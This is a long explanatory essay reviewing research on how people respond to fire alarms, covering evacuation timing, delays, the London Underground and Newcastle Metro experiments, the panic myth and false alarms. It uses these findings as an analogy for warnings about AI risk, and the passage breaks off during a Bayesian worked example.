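# How people respond to fire alarms: evacuation research and what it implies for warnings about AI

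## What a fire alarm is meant to do, and how the response is measured

A fire alarm warns people in a building that there may be a fire, early enough for them to leave before smoke and heat block the way out. It works only if they leave, and fire researchers have spent about fifty years studying whether they do.

People usually do not act on a fire alarm straight away. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public warnings, some time almost always passes between receiving an alert and acting on it. Kuligowski's thesis on the evacuation of the World Trade Center, *Terror Defeated* (2011), opens with an imagined office fire in which everyone stands up at the first beep, divides neatly among the stairs and files out in silence. She calls this "far from reality" and cites research by Hall (2004), which found that over two-thirds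 of people injured in building fires, and over half of those killed, could have got out but were doing something that delayed their safety. Some of them were fighting the fire, rescuing others or already moving through smoke, so the figures reflect more than slow responses to alarms.

How people respond to fire alarms matters to some writers on artificial intelligence because they use the alarm as an analogy for warnings about AI. In an influential 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, assumed that people readily act on fire alarms and argued that no comparable signal would announce dangerous AI. An AI alarm would be an event or finding that made it widely accepted, early enough to matter, that dangerous AI calls for action now. If people often hesitate at real fire alarms, an AI alarm might not prompt action as readily as the analogy implies.

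### The timeline of an evacuation

Fire engineers judge a building by comparing two times. The available safe egress time (ASET) runs from ignition until conditions along the escape route become unsurvivable. The required safe egress time (RSET) runs from ignition until everyone is out. David Purser, who devised much of the method engineers use to calculate RSET, explained it stage by stage in a podcast interview, Fire Science Show's *Fire Fundamentals pt 5* (2024).

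A fire starts, and after a while a person or a smoke detector notices it. That interval is the detection time. The alarm time runs from there until the people at risk get a general warning. At first the warning has no visible effect, and people carry on with what they were doing. Then, one by one, they recognise that something serious is going on and stop. Even now they do not head for the exit. They collect their children, look for belongings, think about the route and try to find out more. Recognition and response together make up the pre-evacuation time, which some sources call pre-movement or pre-travel time. Travel comes last: the walk to the exit, plus any queue at the doors or on the stairs. Engineers add the parts up:

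RSET = detection time + alarm time + pre-evacuation time + travel time

The design passes if ASET > RSET, in practice with some margin added for safety.

The detection and alarm terms can depend on people as well as equipment. In the large public buildings Purser described, the detector signals to a security desk, then someone goes to look and reports to a superior, who telephones another superior, who may want a second look. Managers have reason to check first, since evacuating an airport over a small fire in the baggage area means holding aircraft in the sky. Designers also often build in a delay to filter out false alarms, which are activations with no fire that calls for evacuation. Meanwhile the fire grows, slowly at first and then fast. In the fires with multiple deaths that Purser has examined, he nearly always found early detection followed by delays before anyone warned the occupants.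 He was looking only at fires that had gone badly wrong, so this is no estimate of how often such delays happen. But a researcher who starts timing when the alarm sounds will miss any human hesitation before it.

Researchers don't all count RSET from the same point. In *A Review of International Research Efforts Related to Occupant Pre-movement Behaviour*, written for the New Zealand building research body BRANZ, Whiting (2005) counted it from the first cue to reach the occupants. A cue is anything that can alert a person to a possible fire, such as smoke, noise, an alarm, a message or other people's behaviour. Comparing that RSET with an ASET counted from ignition leaves out all the detection and alarm time, which makes the building look safer than it is.

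### Slow starts and narrow doors

How much pre-evacuation time matters depends on how crowded the building is. Purser told the Fire Science Show that the times at which people start to leave a given space almost always follow a log-normal distribution. Most people start fairly close together, and a few start much later. As an illustration, suppose the median person starts 2 minutes after the alarm and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the times is 0.7. The mean is then about 2.6 minutes. The first 1% of people have started within about 24 seconds, and 99% have started by about 10 minutes.

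In a sparsely occupied space nobody queues, so the place is empty soon after the last person decides to go:

time to clear ≈ pre-evacuation time of the slowest 1% + walking time

In a packed space the first few leavers form a queue at the doors and everybody else joins it. It hardly matters when the slower ones make up their minds, because they would only have been standing in line:

time to clear ≈ pre-evacuation time of the quickest 1% + (number of people ÷ number the exits can pass per minute)

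Two imaginary buildings hold people with the same spread of starting times. On an office floor, detecting the fire and sounding the alarm take a minute each, the walk out takes 2 minutes, and people can escape safely until 12 minutes after the fire starts. In a hall holding 400 people, detection and alarm take half a minute each, 80 people a minute can get through the doors, and the limit for safe escape is 5 minutes.

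| Illustrative figures, in minutes | Office floor | Packed hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASET | 12 | 5 |
| RSET as built | 1 + 1 + 10 + 2 = 14 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 5 = 6.4 |
| RSET with exits twice as wide | 14 | 3.9 |
| RSET with every pre-evacuation time halved | 9 | 6.2 |

As built, neither building can be evacuated in time. On the office floor, wider exits save no time, but halving the pre-evacuation times gets everyone out 3 minutes before the limit instead of 2 minutes after it. In the hall, the same halving saves only 12 seconds, and everyone gets out in time only if the doors are widened. A better alarm is therefore not enough when a crowd has too few exits.

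Apart from the case of the packed hall, most published work agrees with the office example. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) cites several studies in which the pre-evacuation period lasted at least as long as the movement that followed. Whiting reported a sensitivity analysis by Crawford (1999), who varied the inputs of an evacuation model and found that walking speed had an insignificant effect on success compared with detection time, response time and the time available to escape the fire. A recent simulation, *The coupled spread of information and potential-driven motion in evacuating agent populations* (2026), suggests another reason why better routes may not help. Its simulated people pass a warning to their neighbours. The number who had received the warning but never acted depended almost entirely on the share with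 long response delays, whatever the layout. Nobody has calibrated that model on a real evacuation, so the result is a hypothesis to test.

### From cue to action

*The Process of Human Behavior in Fires* (Kuligowski, 2009) describes what people do in the pre-evacuation period, which engineers could once treat as a fixed delay in their calculations. Drawing on research on fires and community disasters, Kuligowski argues that people go through a sequence of steps rather than responding automatically to a cue. They perceive the cue, interpret it (is this a fire?), judge the risk (am I, or is anyone else, in danger?), and decide what to do. Each new piece of information starts the sequence again, and most people go through it several times before they leave.

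People can lose time at the very start if they don't notice the cue, as may happen when they are asleep or have a hearing impairment. They are also less likely to notice a cue when they have spent long hours in the same surroundings or when other people are around. More cues help up to a point, but a person who receives too many at once takes in less.

A person who hears the alarm still has to interpret it as a sign of fire. Kuligowski found that people on their first pass through the sequence tend to assume that nothing bad is happening and that they don't need to act. They are more likely to assume this if they feel safe in the building, and less likely to if several cues agree with one another or they see other people acting as if there were a fire. A bell is only one cue, and it is ambiguous because it sounds the same for a test, a fault and a fire.

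Her table also lists frequent false alarms among the things that make people less likely to conclude that there is a fire, but the literature is less settled on this. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warning systems and how people respond to them, many about hurricanes, floods and similar hazards. They concluded that the "cry wolf" effect had not been shown to hold for warnings in general. Both findings could be right if false alarms make people disregard a bare bell sooner than a warning that gives reasons, though neither work tested this.

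People can believe a fire is real without feeling in danger from it, for example when it is several floors away. Kuligowski cited one study in which people who knew the escape routes were less likely to feel at risk, presumably because they thought they could leave at any time. It is hard to tell how much people's sense of danger affects how long they delay leaving, partly because researchers have measured it in different ways. Kinateder and colleagues compared two studies of the 2001 World Trade Center attacks. Kuligowski and Mileti used a question about whether other people were in danger of being killed, and found no direct effect on delay among 803 occupants. Gershon and colleagues used several questions, including how serious the situation seemed, and found that among 1,444 occupants, those who thought it serious left with less delay.

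Kuligowski compared interviews with two men who were in the north tower that day and responded very differently to the same cues. Both felt the building jolt and heard the explosion above them. One thought it was another bombing like the one in 1993, told the people in his section to get out, and left within minutes. The other reasoned that nothing ever happens in America. He stayed while customers phoned with news of an explosion, most of his department left and urged him to come too, and his group looked for the source of a burning smell. He decided to leave only when he heard that a second aircraft had struck, 16 minutes after the first.

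Someone who feels at risk may still do something other than leave. Whiting compared the most common first actions in two surveys from the 1970s. Bryan's American respondents notified others, got dressed, gathered their family, left the building or entered it. Wood's British respondents fought the fire, went to where it was, closed the door on it, pulled the alarm or turned off appliances. Leaving is not on the British list, and neither list includes panicked flight, which officials have often feared but researchers seldom find. Most of these actions are sensible on their own, and several protect other people, but each takes time. Even people who have decided to leave can be delayed, as in Mileti and Sorensen's example of a family that cannot find its pet.

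The last step is also the one Kuligowski's account covered in least detail. Her 2009 table covers perception, interpretation and the judgement of risk, and shows the direction of each factor's influence but not its size. She had found few studies that linked a particular interpretation of the situation to a particular action. Her account is more useful for explaining why people delay than for predicting how long they will.

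### Milling

People spend much of the delay before acting on what disaster researchers call milling, which means seeking and exchanging information with others to decide what is happening and what to do. Kuligowski traced the idea to the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, who from 1957 onwards developed a theory of how groups behave when the usual rules give no guidance. In their account, people talk and watch each other to work out what happened, what they should do and who should act first. Someone proposes an explanation, the others accept it or don't, and the group arrives at a new norm for the situation. Critics replied that people bring their pasts to this process. McPhail argued that roles and experience from before the emergency affect who speaks and who is listened to, which matters in any building where a manager or fire warden is present.

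Mileti and Sorensen found the same behaviour in community disasters and called it confirmation. In their sequence, people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it applies to them and decide what to do, and they look for confirmation throughout. They describe people who have just received a warning as "information hungry". These people ring friends and relatives to ask what they think of the warning and what they plan to do, and such calls are the main reason telephone lines jam after a public warning.

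Milling is a reasonable response to a signal that could mean several things, and it often ends with people correctly deciding to go, but it can take dangerously long. The disaster researchers Lindell and Perry argued that an ambiguous warning can keep people seeking and weighing information until it is too late to act. A fuller message should shorten this process. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) found that longer warnings left people less inclined to search for more information than short ones did, and so reduced the delay. Practitioners now use a checklist, described in *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti*, of what a warning should contain: its source, the hazard, the location, guidance on what to do, and the time. People who hear only a bell have to find out nearly all of this themselves.

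One experiment goes against the idea that warnings prompt people to look for more information. In *A Walk in the Park*, participants moved through a virtual city, and some received weather warnings from an app. The warnings made no difference to whether participants intended to look for more information, but those who felt more anxious at that moment were more likely to intend to. Intending to look something up is very different from asking colleagues whether an alarm is a drill, and a weather app is very different from a siren. Still, the result suggests that anxiety, more than the warning itself, may prompt people to search.

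### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study how people respond to fire alarms in four main ways. In unannounced drills, they hide cameras, sound the alarm and time everyone without telling participants that it is a drill, though whether the times carry over to real fires is disputed. Interviews and surveys of survivors reveal what people thought and why they waited, but they depend on memory and leave out the dead. Video of real emergencies doesn't rely on memory, but it seldom reveals what anyone was thinking. Virtual reality lets an experimenter vary one cue at a time without danger, but participants know they are safe.

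Video is the most direct evidence on the opening question. Van der Wal, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*, collected 126 clips of 107 real incidents, from fires to shootings. They counted a response as delayed if most of the visible people took 30 seconds or more to start leaving, or if something else held them up, such as congestion or picking up belongings. They saw delay in 49% of the clips with an alarm sounding and in 28% of those without. Delay was also rarer where there was a visible threat, and once the researchers allowed for that and for other kinds of warning, the link with alarms was too uncertain to show that alarms slow people down (an odds ratio of 1.89, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 5.67). The clips do show that an alarm can be ringing in a real emergency while most of the people in view have not yet started to leave.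 Bystanders, evacuees and other visitors filmed 83% of the clips, and incidents that nobody thought worth filming are missing from the sample.

Evidence from drills is also biased towards places where drills are easy to run. Purser recalled in the Fire Science Show interview that the early figures for pre-evacuation time came from a smallish number of experiments, and that the most convenient subjects were people in university classrooms and offices. Homes have been studied least. Most have no building-wide alarm and nobody in charge who could order a drill, so nearly all the money and research went to shops, offices, stations and other buildings that have both.

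## An underground station in Newcastle: a bell compared with spoken instructions

On the evening of 18 November 1987 a fire started under a wooden escalator at King's Cross, one of the busiest stations on the London Underground. A passenger reported it at about 19:30. Nine minutes later police officers decided to clear the station and sent passengers from the deep platforms up a neighbouring set of escalators into the ticket hall. At 19:45 flames burst out of the escalator shaft into the hall, and the fire killed 31 people.

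Sime (1999), in *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters*, reviewed the official inquiries into the King's Cross fire, four other major fires and the crowd crush at Hillsborough football ground. He described a pattern of delayed warnings to the public and linked it to mistaken beliefs about panic.

By then Sime had helped test what a prompt warning could do. The Tyne and Wear Passenger Transport Executive, the public body responsible for Newcastle's Metro, wanted to know how well its communication system would work in an emergency evacuation. Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, first studied how passengers found their way around the underground stations on ordinary days. They then staged five evacuations at Monument, the station with the most complicated layout, using a scenario modelled on the King's Cross fire.

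### Five evacuations at Monument

The alarm bell rang in all five evacuations, and the researchers varied what came with it. One crowd heard only the bell. Another also had two members of staff to direct them. A third heard an announcement to evacuate that gave no reason or route. A fourth had two staff and directive messages, which are announcements of what has happened, where, and what each group of listeners should do. The last crowd had no staff assigned to help but heard improved directive messages that said there was a fire.

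Proulx and Sime measured how long people in the concourse and at the foot of the escalator took to start moving, and how long the station took to empty.

| Added to the bell | Concourse crowd starts to move (min:sec) | Crowd at foot of escalator starts to move | Station clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8:15 | 9:00 | Never |
| Two staff | 2:15 | 3:00 | 8:00 |
| Bare message to evacuate | 1:15 | 7:40 | 10:30 |
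| Two staff and directive messages | 1:15 | 1:30 | 6:45 |
| Directive messages naming the fire | 1:30 | 1:00 | 5:45, apart from two late groups |

With only a bell ringing, the people in the concourse stayed where they were for 8 minutes 15 seconds, until firefighters who were standing by told them to move. They might have waited much longer if nobody had stepped in. Van der Wal and colleagues, who call the experiment seminal, put the evacuation time with the bell alone at up to 9 minutes, which matches when the second crowd set off. The station was still not empty when the exercise ended.

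With directive messages, both crowds were moving within a minute and a half. In the four runs that cleared the station, it was empty between about 3 and 5 minutes after the later of the two crowds set off. The best run was faster than the run with the bare message mostly because people at the foot of the escalator spent less time standing there.

At King's Cross, six minutes passed between the decision to evacuate and the fire's eruption into the ticket hall. Of the five runs at Monument, only the one with messages naming the fire took less than six minutes, and even then two groups were still inside. The stations and crowds were different, so we can't use this comparison to estimate how many people a better announcement would have saved at King's Cross. But a crowd there that waited eight minutes for someone to explain a bell would still have been waiting when the fire reached the ticket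 hall.

The bare message moved the concourse crowd as fast as any other warning did, but people at the foot of the escalator stayed there for 7 minutes and 40 seconds. The most likely explanation is that the two groups faced different decisions. People on the concourse can obey an order to evacuate in an obvious way, by walking out to the street. People at the foot of the escalator can go up, wait for a train or look for another passage, and if there is a fire somewhere in the station, one of those choices may be wrong. An order to evacuate doesn't specify which to take. In the run with the best messages, people left by train as well as through the exits.

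Staff working without announcements got both crowds moving within three minutes, and this run was two and a half minutes faster than the one with the bare message. But the staff directed people up to the concourse, towards the supposed fire, much as the police at King's Cross had done. In a real fire, some of those passengers would have walked into smoke. People tend to follow a person in uniform, which helps only if that person knows where the fire is. A recorded or broadcast instruction can go wrong in the same way, as in the south tower of the World Trade Center in 2001, where an announcement encouraged people to return to their offices.

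Each of the five conditions was tested only once, all in the same station. Crowds vary, so the one-minute difference between 6:45 and 5:45 is very weak evidence about whether staff add anything to a good message. Chance differences between crowds are much less likely to explain the gap between eight minutes and one. The results also don't show which part of the best message made it effective, because it both named the fire and told people where to go.

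The staff expected a drill, so they were probably readier to act than usual, and the runs that relied on them may have gone faster than they otherwise would. There was also no smoke. In a real fire, passengers who heard only a bell might have smelled or seen something that made them move before eight minutes were up.

### What a bell leaves out

A later experiment in a Polish road tunnel bears on that last point, because its participants had smoke as well as a siren. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* follows passengers on a bus that stopped in the tunnel as artificial smoke began to surround it. They knew they were in an evacuation experiment, but not what would happen. When they noticed the smoke, they talked about it and stayed in their seats. The siren started at 13 seconds. According to the paper, everyone became alarmed but remained seated. Then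 a recorded voice announced a fire alarm and told people to leave their vehicles and go to the nearest emergency exit. The first two groups, nine people, decided to get off at 27 seconds, and the next few got up at 50.

The researchers concluded that the voice message was needed to get the first people moving. The sequence of events fits that conclusion, but there was no second bus whose passengers heard only the siren, so nobody can say how long people would have stayed seated without the message. The siren also sounded for only a few seconds, much less than the eight minutes of bell.

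One problem with a bell is that people don't know what it means. Benthorn and Frantzich (1996), in *Fire alarm in a public building*, tested this on 64 customers at an IKEA store in Helsingborg, Sweden. They told the customers that the experiment was about announcements, without mentioning fire. Each customer stood alone in the store wearing wireless headphones and was told to act on anything they heard as if it came from the store's loudspeakers. They heard a bell for 10 seconds, then 10 seconds of silence, then a spoken request to leave by the marked exits because of a technical failure, with an explanation of where the children from the play area had gone.

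Afterwards, 19% of the customers said they had first taken the bell for a fire alarm, and another 5% for an evacuation signal. The most common answer, given by 41%, was a general alarm or warning. Others thought it was a school bell, and 9% had not heard it. By contrast, 88% took the spoken message to mean a serious problem, an evacuation or a fire. Benthorn and Frantzich warned that the low volume in the headphones might have made the bell harder to recognise, and they had not measured the sound level.

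Most customers could repeat the main points of the announcement, yet 31% stood still until the experimenter suggested that they do something. Some may not have realised that they were supposed to walk anywhere. Benthorn and Frantzich thought it quite likely that people also hesitated to do something unusual and risk looking foolish. The customers who did react took 35 seconds on average. The researchers considered this unrealistically quick, since people may have guessed that it was a test.

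The announcement also left customers to choose their own exit. When the emergency exit was shut and about as far away as the checkouts, 13 of 15 people headed for the checkouts, the way out they knew. When the emergency exit stood open, so that people could see outside, and the checkouts were twice as far away, 15 of 16 used the emergency exit. A message that names an exit might have some of the same effect as an open door, but Benthorn and Frantzich did not test such a message.

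British researchers had been working on this problem before King's Cross. *Informative Warnings* (Tong and Canter, 1985), funded by the Fire Research Station, a government laboratory, used interviews to evaluate fire alarms in the buildings where people encountered them. The idea was that a warning system should give information about the fire instead of only making a noise, and several years of work on how to do this followed. *Psychological aspects of informative fire warning systems* (Canter, Powell and Booker, 1988) brought together simulations in several buildings and discussed how to train people to use the systems. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Components of Informative Fire Warning Systems* (Geyer, Bellamy and colleagues, 1988) studied spoken messages, text on a 16-character display, flat and three-dimensional graphics, and a conventional alarm tone. *Experimental programme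 to investigate informative fire warning characteristics for motivating fast evacuation* (Bellamy and Geyer, 1990) tested displays and messages further.

According to the trade magazine Building, research by Brian Piggott of the Fire Research Station found that 13% of people reacted to a bell and 75% to a voice giving evacuation instructions. The figures come from a recollection in the magazine of a 1980s television programme, not directly from the original data, so they deserve less weight than the times from Monument.

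David Purser, whose account of evacuation timing opened the previous section, provides better evidence that the Monument result holds elsewhere. He used hidden cameras to film people leaving a theatre, a shopping centre, a big office block and a university classroom, some after a sounder and some after long or short voice messages. According to *The Relationship between Different Types of Alarm Sounds and Children's Perceived Risk*, people started to leave sooner after a voice message, and their starting times varied less. The smaller variation matters most in sparsely occupied buildings, where the slowest starters determine how long it takes to clear the building.

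People who ignore a bell may be acting reasonably. John Drury, a psychologist at the University of Sussex who studies crowds in emergencies, told PSI Magazine, a security trade publication, that people who judge a bell to be a test or a malfunction are often correct. The same article quotes Siemens, which sells voice alarm systems, but Drury's point does not depend on any product. If most bells are tests or faults, a person who hears one and waits for a second cue will usually be right to do so.

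Voice announcements are now routine on the London Underground, but they are not necessarily directive. Transport for London's *Emergency evacuation on the Tube* gives the standard wording for emergencies such as fires. Passengers hear that there is a "reported emergency", that the station is being evacuated and that they should leave immediately, but not what the emergency is or where. This is close to the bare message at Monument, which worked in the concourse and failed at the foot of the escalator. Passengers may get more than the script, because the wording can vary and Transport for London says staff will tell them the safest route if necessary.

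### The fear of panic

People in charge often hold back news of a fire, even though telling people can get them out faster. One reason is that they fear the news itself will cause panic. *Panic Kills* (Moore, 1987) appeared in a British police journal the summer before the King's Cross fire. It discussed the fire at Bradford City's football ground, the riot at the Heysel Stadium and an aircraft fire at Manchester Airport, and considered how police could prepare for mass panic. Moore's remedies included proper evacuation plans and effective ways of communicating with the crowd, so fear of panic need not lead those in charge to withhold information.

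It often does, though. *Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) describes the reasoning behind this. An official who believes that people cannot handle a threat rationally will regard panic as a certain result of a warning, while the disaster is only a possibility. The sensible policy would then be to wait until the last minute, when the expected harm from the disaster has grown as large as the expected harm from the panic.

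Quarantelli and Dynes, who studied disasters at Ohio State University, thought the first step was false, because people who receive a warning are far more likely to stay where they are than to stampede. Before Hurricane Carla reached Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left the coast, in what was then by far the largest evacuation in recent American history. An intensive campaign had given over half the population more than four days' notice. Even so, about 35% of residents stayed in their own homes and another 22% moved only within their community. When two hurricanes hit a New England city in quick succession, only 4% of residents evacuated each time.

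People who do leave tend to look after one another. In a sudden flood evacuation in Denver in 1965, 92% of family members left together. Quarantelli and Dynes distinguished this kind of flight from panic, which they defined as fleeing without any consideration for others. One of them had studied panic for twenty years and could name no more than a handful of clear cases outside warfare that involved more than three or four dozen people.

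Thirty years later the evidence pointed the same way. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes research by Johnson on a nightclub fire and a crush at a rock concert. Most people there kept cooperating, and strong fear did not lead them to trample others. The paper also describes a Swedish radio programme that reported a fictitious nuclear accident. Within an hour other media reported widespread panic, but researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and none had fled.

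Fire researchers reached similar conclusions about buildings. John Keating and the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus had reviewed the literature on behaviour in fires in 1974, and in *Myth of Panic*, Keating (1982) recalled that they were most struck by how little data there was. People had been confident about panic with little evidence. Keating proposed that panic requires four elements: hope of escape as the chances dwindle, behaviour that spreads from person to person, aggressive concern for one's own safety, and irrational responses. *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, from CTIF, the international association of fire and rescue services, uses his account and adds that talk of panic can shift the blame for a tragedy from the building's design to the people inside it. Sime went further and questioned whether researchers should use the term at all.

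A fair objection to this literature is that almost anything is rare if it is defined strictly enough. People can die in a crush at a door without anyone in it having been selfish or irrational, and a manager still has to prevent that crush even if sociologists wouldn't call it panic. In a second episode of the Fire Science Show (2024), the fire safety researcher Daniel Nilsson discussed whether panic is a myth, a reality or both, and distinguished non-rational from irrational behaviour. The hurricane evidence doesn't settle the manager's problem either, since a coastline has no single exit for everyone to reach at once.

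Monument is a better comparison. Directive messages there produced what Proulx and Sime described as rapid and safe evacuations, and telling passengers about a fire did not cause the disorder that officials feared. This was a mild test because there was no smoke in the station, but officials feared the effects of the announcement, which the passengers believed was real.

The conditions under which people do panic strengthen the case against withholding a warning. Quarantelli and Dynes thought panic took an unusual combination: people believe they may be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing, the threat to life is sudden and direct, and others nearby have abandoned them. Quarantelli added that people must still see some hope of escape, since those who know they are completely trapped, as in a sunken submarine, do not panic. A manager who says nothing until smoke is visible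 helps create these conditions, whereas an early warning removes most of them, because people start to leave while the exits are open and there is time to use them.

Queueing calculations support the same conclusion, even if everyone stays calm. In the packed hall from the previous section, with the wider doors that let 160 people a minute through, all 400 occupants could get out in 3.9 minutes, about a minute before the limit for safe escape. If the manager delays the warning by 2 minutes to avoid alarming anyone, roughly 140 people are still inside when the limit arrives, and they may well push. An observer who sees only the last minute could easily conclude that the crowd panicked and that the manager had been right to worry.

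Officials and journalists make a related mistake when they apply the word "panic" to people who are being careful. *Tsunami Risk Communication* (Lanard and Sandman, 2005) discusses the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, when fear of causing panic contributed to a decision not to warn people. A few days later, after warnings that aftershocks might bring a second wave, thousands of seaside residents went to higher ground. No wave came, and the media reported that the residents had panicked. Officials still have to decide whether to alert the public during building fires. In Hong Kong, they sent no phone alert during the 2025 fire at the Wang Fuk Court housing estate.

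## Apartment buildings: false alarms and residents who stay

In the Newcastle experiments, staff could speak to everyone in the station at once. Few apartment buildings have anyone who can do that. When a bell rings in the corridor, residents are in their own apartments and have to work out for themselves what it means. *Resident Decision-Making*, a review for the British government by Gwynne, Templeton and Spearpoint, points out that residents in separate apartments don't all receive the same cues. One household may smell smoke while the people next door hear only the bell.

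### Drills in four Canadian buildings

Guylène Proulx, who had run the Newcastle experiments with Sime, later studied apartment buildings at the National Research Council of Canada. In *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, Proulx (1994) reported on drills in four mid-rise buildings with about 100 apartments each. The residents included children, older people and people with disabilities. The printed fire procedures required everyone to leave or move to an area of refuge. Local fire departments took part, and video cameras around the buildings recorded when people set off.

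The quickest residents started to leave after 30 seconds and the slowest after more than 24 minutes. Most of those who heard the alarm started after about two and a half minutes. *Evacuation* (2002), an article by Proulx and the engineer Ken Richardson in Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that residents in mid-rise experiments took 2.5 to 5.3 minutes to start. Those are presumably averages, since individuals varied far more.

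Before leaving, residents got dressed, gathered valuables, looked for children and pets, and checked the corridor or the view from the window. Whiting adds that some went out onto the balcony. People at home have more to do before leaving than people at work, who are already dressed and have no pets to find.

A memo had told residents that a drill would be held in the coming week, but not the day or time. Anyone who heard the bell could therefore guess that it was the drill. This may have led some people to respond more quickly, because they were expecting it, and others more slowly, because they assumed there was no fire.

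The alarm was so faint in some apartments that residents learned of the drill only from other people or from the fire engines' sirens. Proulx and Richardson explain that Canadian codes require at least 75 decibels in bedrooms, to wake people, and allow no more than 100 anywhere, to protect hearing. The sound of a corridor bell can therefore lose at most 25 decibels on its way to the bed. Closed doors and soft furnishings can easily absorb that much, so many buildings need a sounder in every apartment.

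Residents seldom have to queue for the stairs, so the time it takes to empty the building depends on when the last people start to leave. Even if the typical delay is two and a half minutes, the building won't be empty after twenty if someone on the fifth floor still hasn't heard the bell.

### What residents did in real fires

Most data on pre-evacuation times come from drills. *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, by Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, contains times for 13,591 people in 16 countries, from 103 drills and only 9 fires. Whiting describes an earlier database of 21 evacuations, 7 of them in real fires. Delays in unannounced drills could be short and fairly consistent, while delays in fires varied enormously.

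Brennan (1997), in *Timing Human Response In Real Fires*, reconstructed two high-rise fires from occupants' memories and the few precise times available. People took much longer to start leaving in the apartment building than in the office building. The apartment fire started at about 3:30 a.m. on the third of 18 floors. According to Whiting's summary, the alarm was the first cue for most residents, yet fewer than half of the roughly 200 people inside left. Many of those who left waited more than 10 minutes, until other residents or firefighters told them to go. One person heard firefighters knock about 12 minutes after the alarm and left some time after television crews arrived at 18 minutes. Delays ranged from one minute to more than 20, much as in drills under similar conditions, and varied widely even among people on the same floor.

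Proulx also surveyed residents after a fire in which staying was safer for most people than trying to leave. At five in the morning on 6 January 1995, a man in apartment 509 of the Forest Laneway building in North York, Toronto, found his sofa on fire. According to the Firefighter Podcast, he tried and failed to put it out, then fled, leaving his front door open. The fire barely spread, but smoke filled the stairwells and killed six people, all of them above the twentieth floor.

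Of the residents Proulx surveyed, 71% decided to stay in the building, and all of them had looked into the corridor or stairwell before deciding. The other 64 tried to leave, but only 18 got out. Smoke drove the remaining 46 back to their own flats or to those of friends and neighbours. It is hard to say how long anyone waited, because residents answered the questionnaire up to three weeks later and tended to round times to the nearest five minutes, or even half hour.

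The people who stayed heard or saw that something was wrong, checked the way out and made a decision that probably protected them, so their staying shouldn't be counted as a failure of the alarm. But the survey can't include the six who died, and it doesn't show how many of those who stayed could have walked out safely in the first few minutes.

Brennan, in *Modelling Cue Recognition and Pre-Evacuation Response*, nevertheless describes delay in responding as strongly associated with injury and death. The two findings are compatible if leaving becomes more dangerous with time. At first, a resident can walk down clear stairs. Once smoke has filled the stairs, staying in a flat with its door shut, several floors from the fire, may be safer, and leaving after a long delay would be the most dangerous choice.

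### Four reasons for ignoring an alarm

*Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (Proulx, 2000) gives four reasons: people don't hear the alarm, don't recognise it, don't believe it, or don't know what to do. John Comey, who runs a fire-protection company, offered a similar list in a lecture described in Engineers Ireland's *Technological Aids to Fire Evacuation in Buildings*: recognition, audibility and confidence in the system. His list omits knowing what to do, which matters a great deal in apartment buildings because the right action there is sometimes to stay.

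An international standard defines an alarm signal of three pulses followed by a pause, which should mean "evacuate the building immediately" anywhere in the world. Canada's 1995 building code required it in new alarm systems. National Research Council Canada then published a study by Proulx and the audiology researcher Chantal Laroche that tested whether the public knew the signal. They approached 307 people in shopping centres, offices, libraries and airports, played them six sounds through headphones, and asked whether they had heard each one before, what it meant and how urgent it seemed.

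| Sound | Had heard it before | Knew what it meant | Urgency, from 1 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car horn | 97% | 98% | 4.93 |
| Truck reversing | 91% | 71% | 5.60 |
| Fire alarm bell | 58% | 50% | 7.17 |
| "Slow whoop" fire alarm | 52% | 23% | 6.01 |
| Three-pulse evacuation signal | 71% | 6% | 3.97 |
| Industrial warning buzzer | 81% | 2% | 4.91 |

Only 17 people identified the three-pulse signal as a fire or evacuation alarm. Many more thought they had heard it before, but they usually took it for a domestic sound, such as a busy telephone line or an alarm clock. Participants rated it the least urgent of the six sounds, below a reversing truck. People who identified a sound as a fire alarm generally rated it as more urgent, so part of the problem is that nobody had taught participants what the three-pulse signal meant.

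Hearing the signal through headphones in a shopping centre is very different from hearing it loudly in your own corridor, where you have more clues to what it means. More buildings have also installed the signal since the 2001 study. But Proulx and Laroche thought it unrealistic to expect people to start leaving as soon as they heard the signal, even if they recognized it. They thought staff or a voice message would always have to confirm it.

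### What a bell alone should make a resident believe

Someone who hears and recognises the alarm still has to decide whether to believe it. According to Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, 7% of the 31.6 million calls American fire departments received in 2013 were false alarms. That is about 2.2 million false alarms, compared with 487,500 fires in buildings and other structures, or between four and five for every such fire.

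The chance that a particular bell means fire may well be lower than these figures suggest, because many fires never set off a building's alarm and building staff can reset a false alarm without calling anyone. On the other hand, the false alarms include prank calls and bomb scares in which no bell rang. According to Proulx and Richardson's article, 45% of the nuisance alarms reported by American fire departments were system malfunctions, 27% were unintentional calls, 15.8% were malicious calls and the rest were other false alarms.

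British fire services have also begun to take the odds of a false alarm into account. Since July 2023, the Scottish service has not sent crews to automatic alarms in most workplaces unless someone confirms a fire. London's fire brigade adopted a similar policy for most commercial buildings during the day in October 2024. Both still respond to automatic alarms in homes.

To see what a resident should make of a bell, suppose that a building's alarm goes off 20 times for every real fire, so that 19 of the 20 are false. The figure is invented, but it isn't extreme. With no other information, the chance of a fire is 1 in 20, or 5%, and the odds are 1 to 19. Bayes' rule shows how each further cue should change them:

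new odds = old odds × (chance of the cue in a real fire ÷ chance of the cue in a false alarm)

Suppose a resident who opens the door would smell smoke in 60% of real fires and 3% of false alarms. Smoke is 20 times as likely to be smelled in a real fire as in a false alarm, so smelling it raises the odds of a real fire from 1:19 to 20:19. The other rows below use equally rough assumptions.

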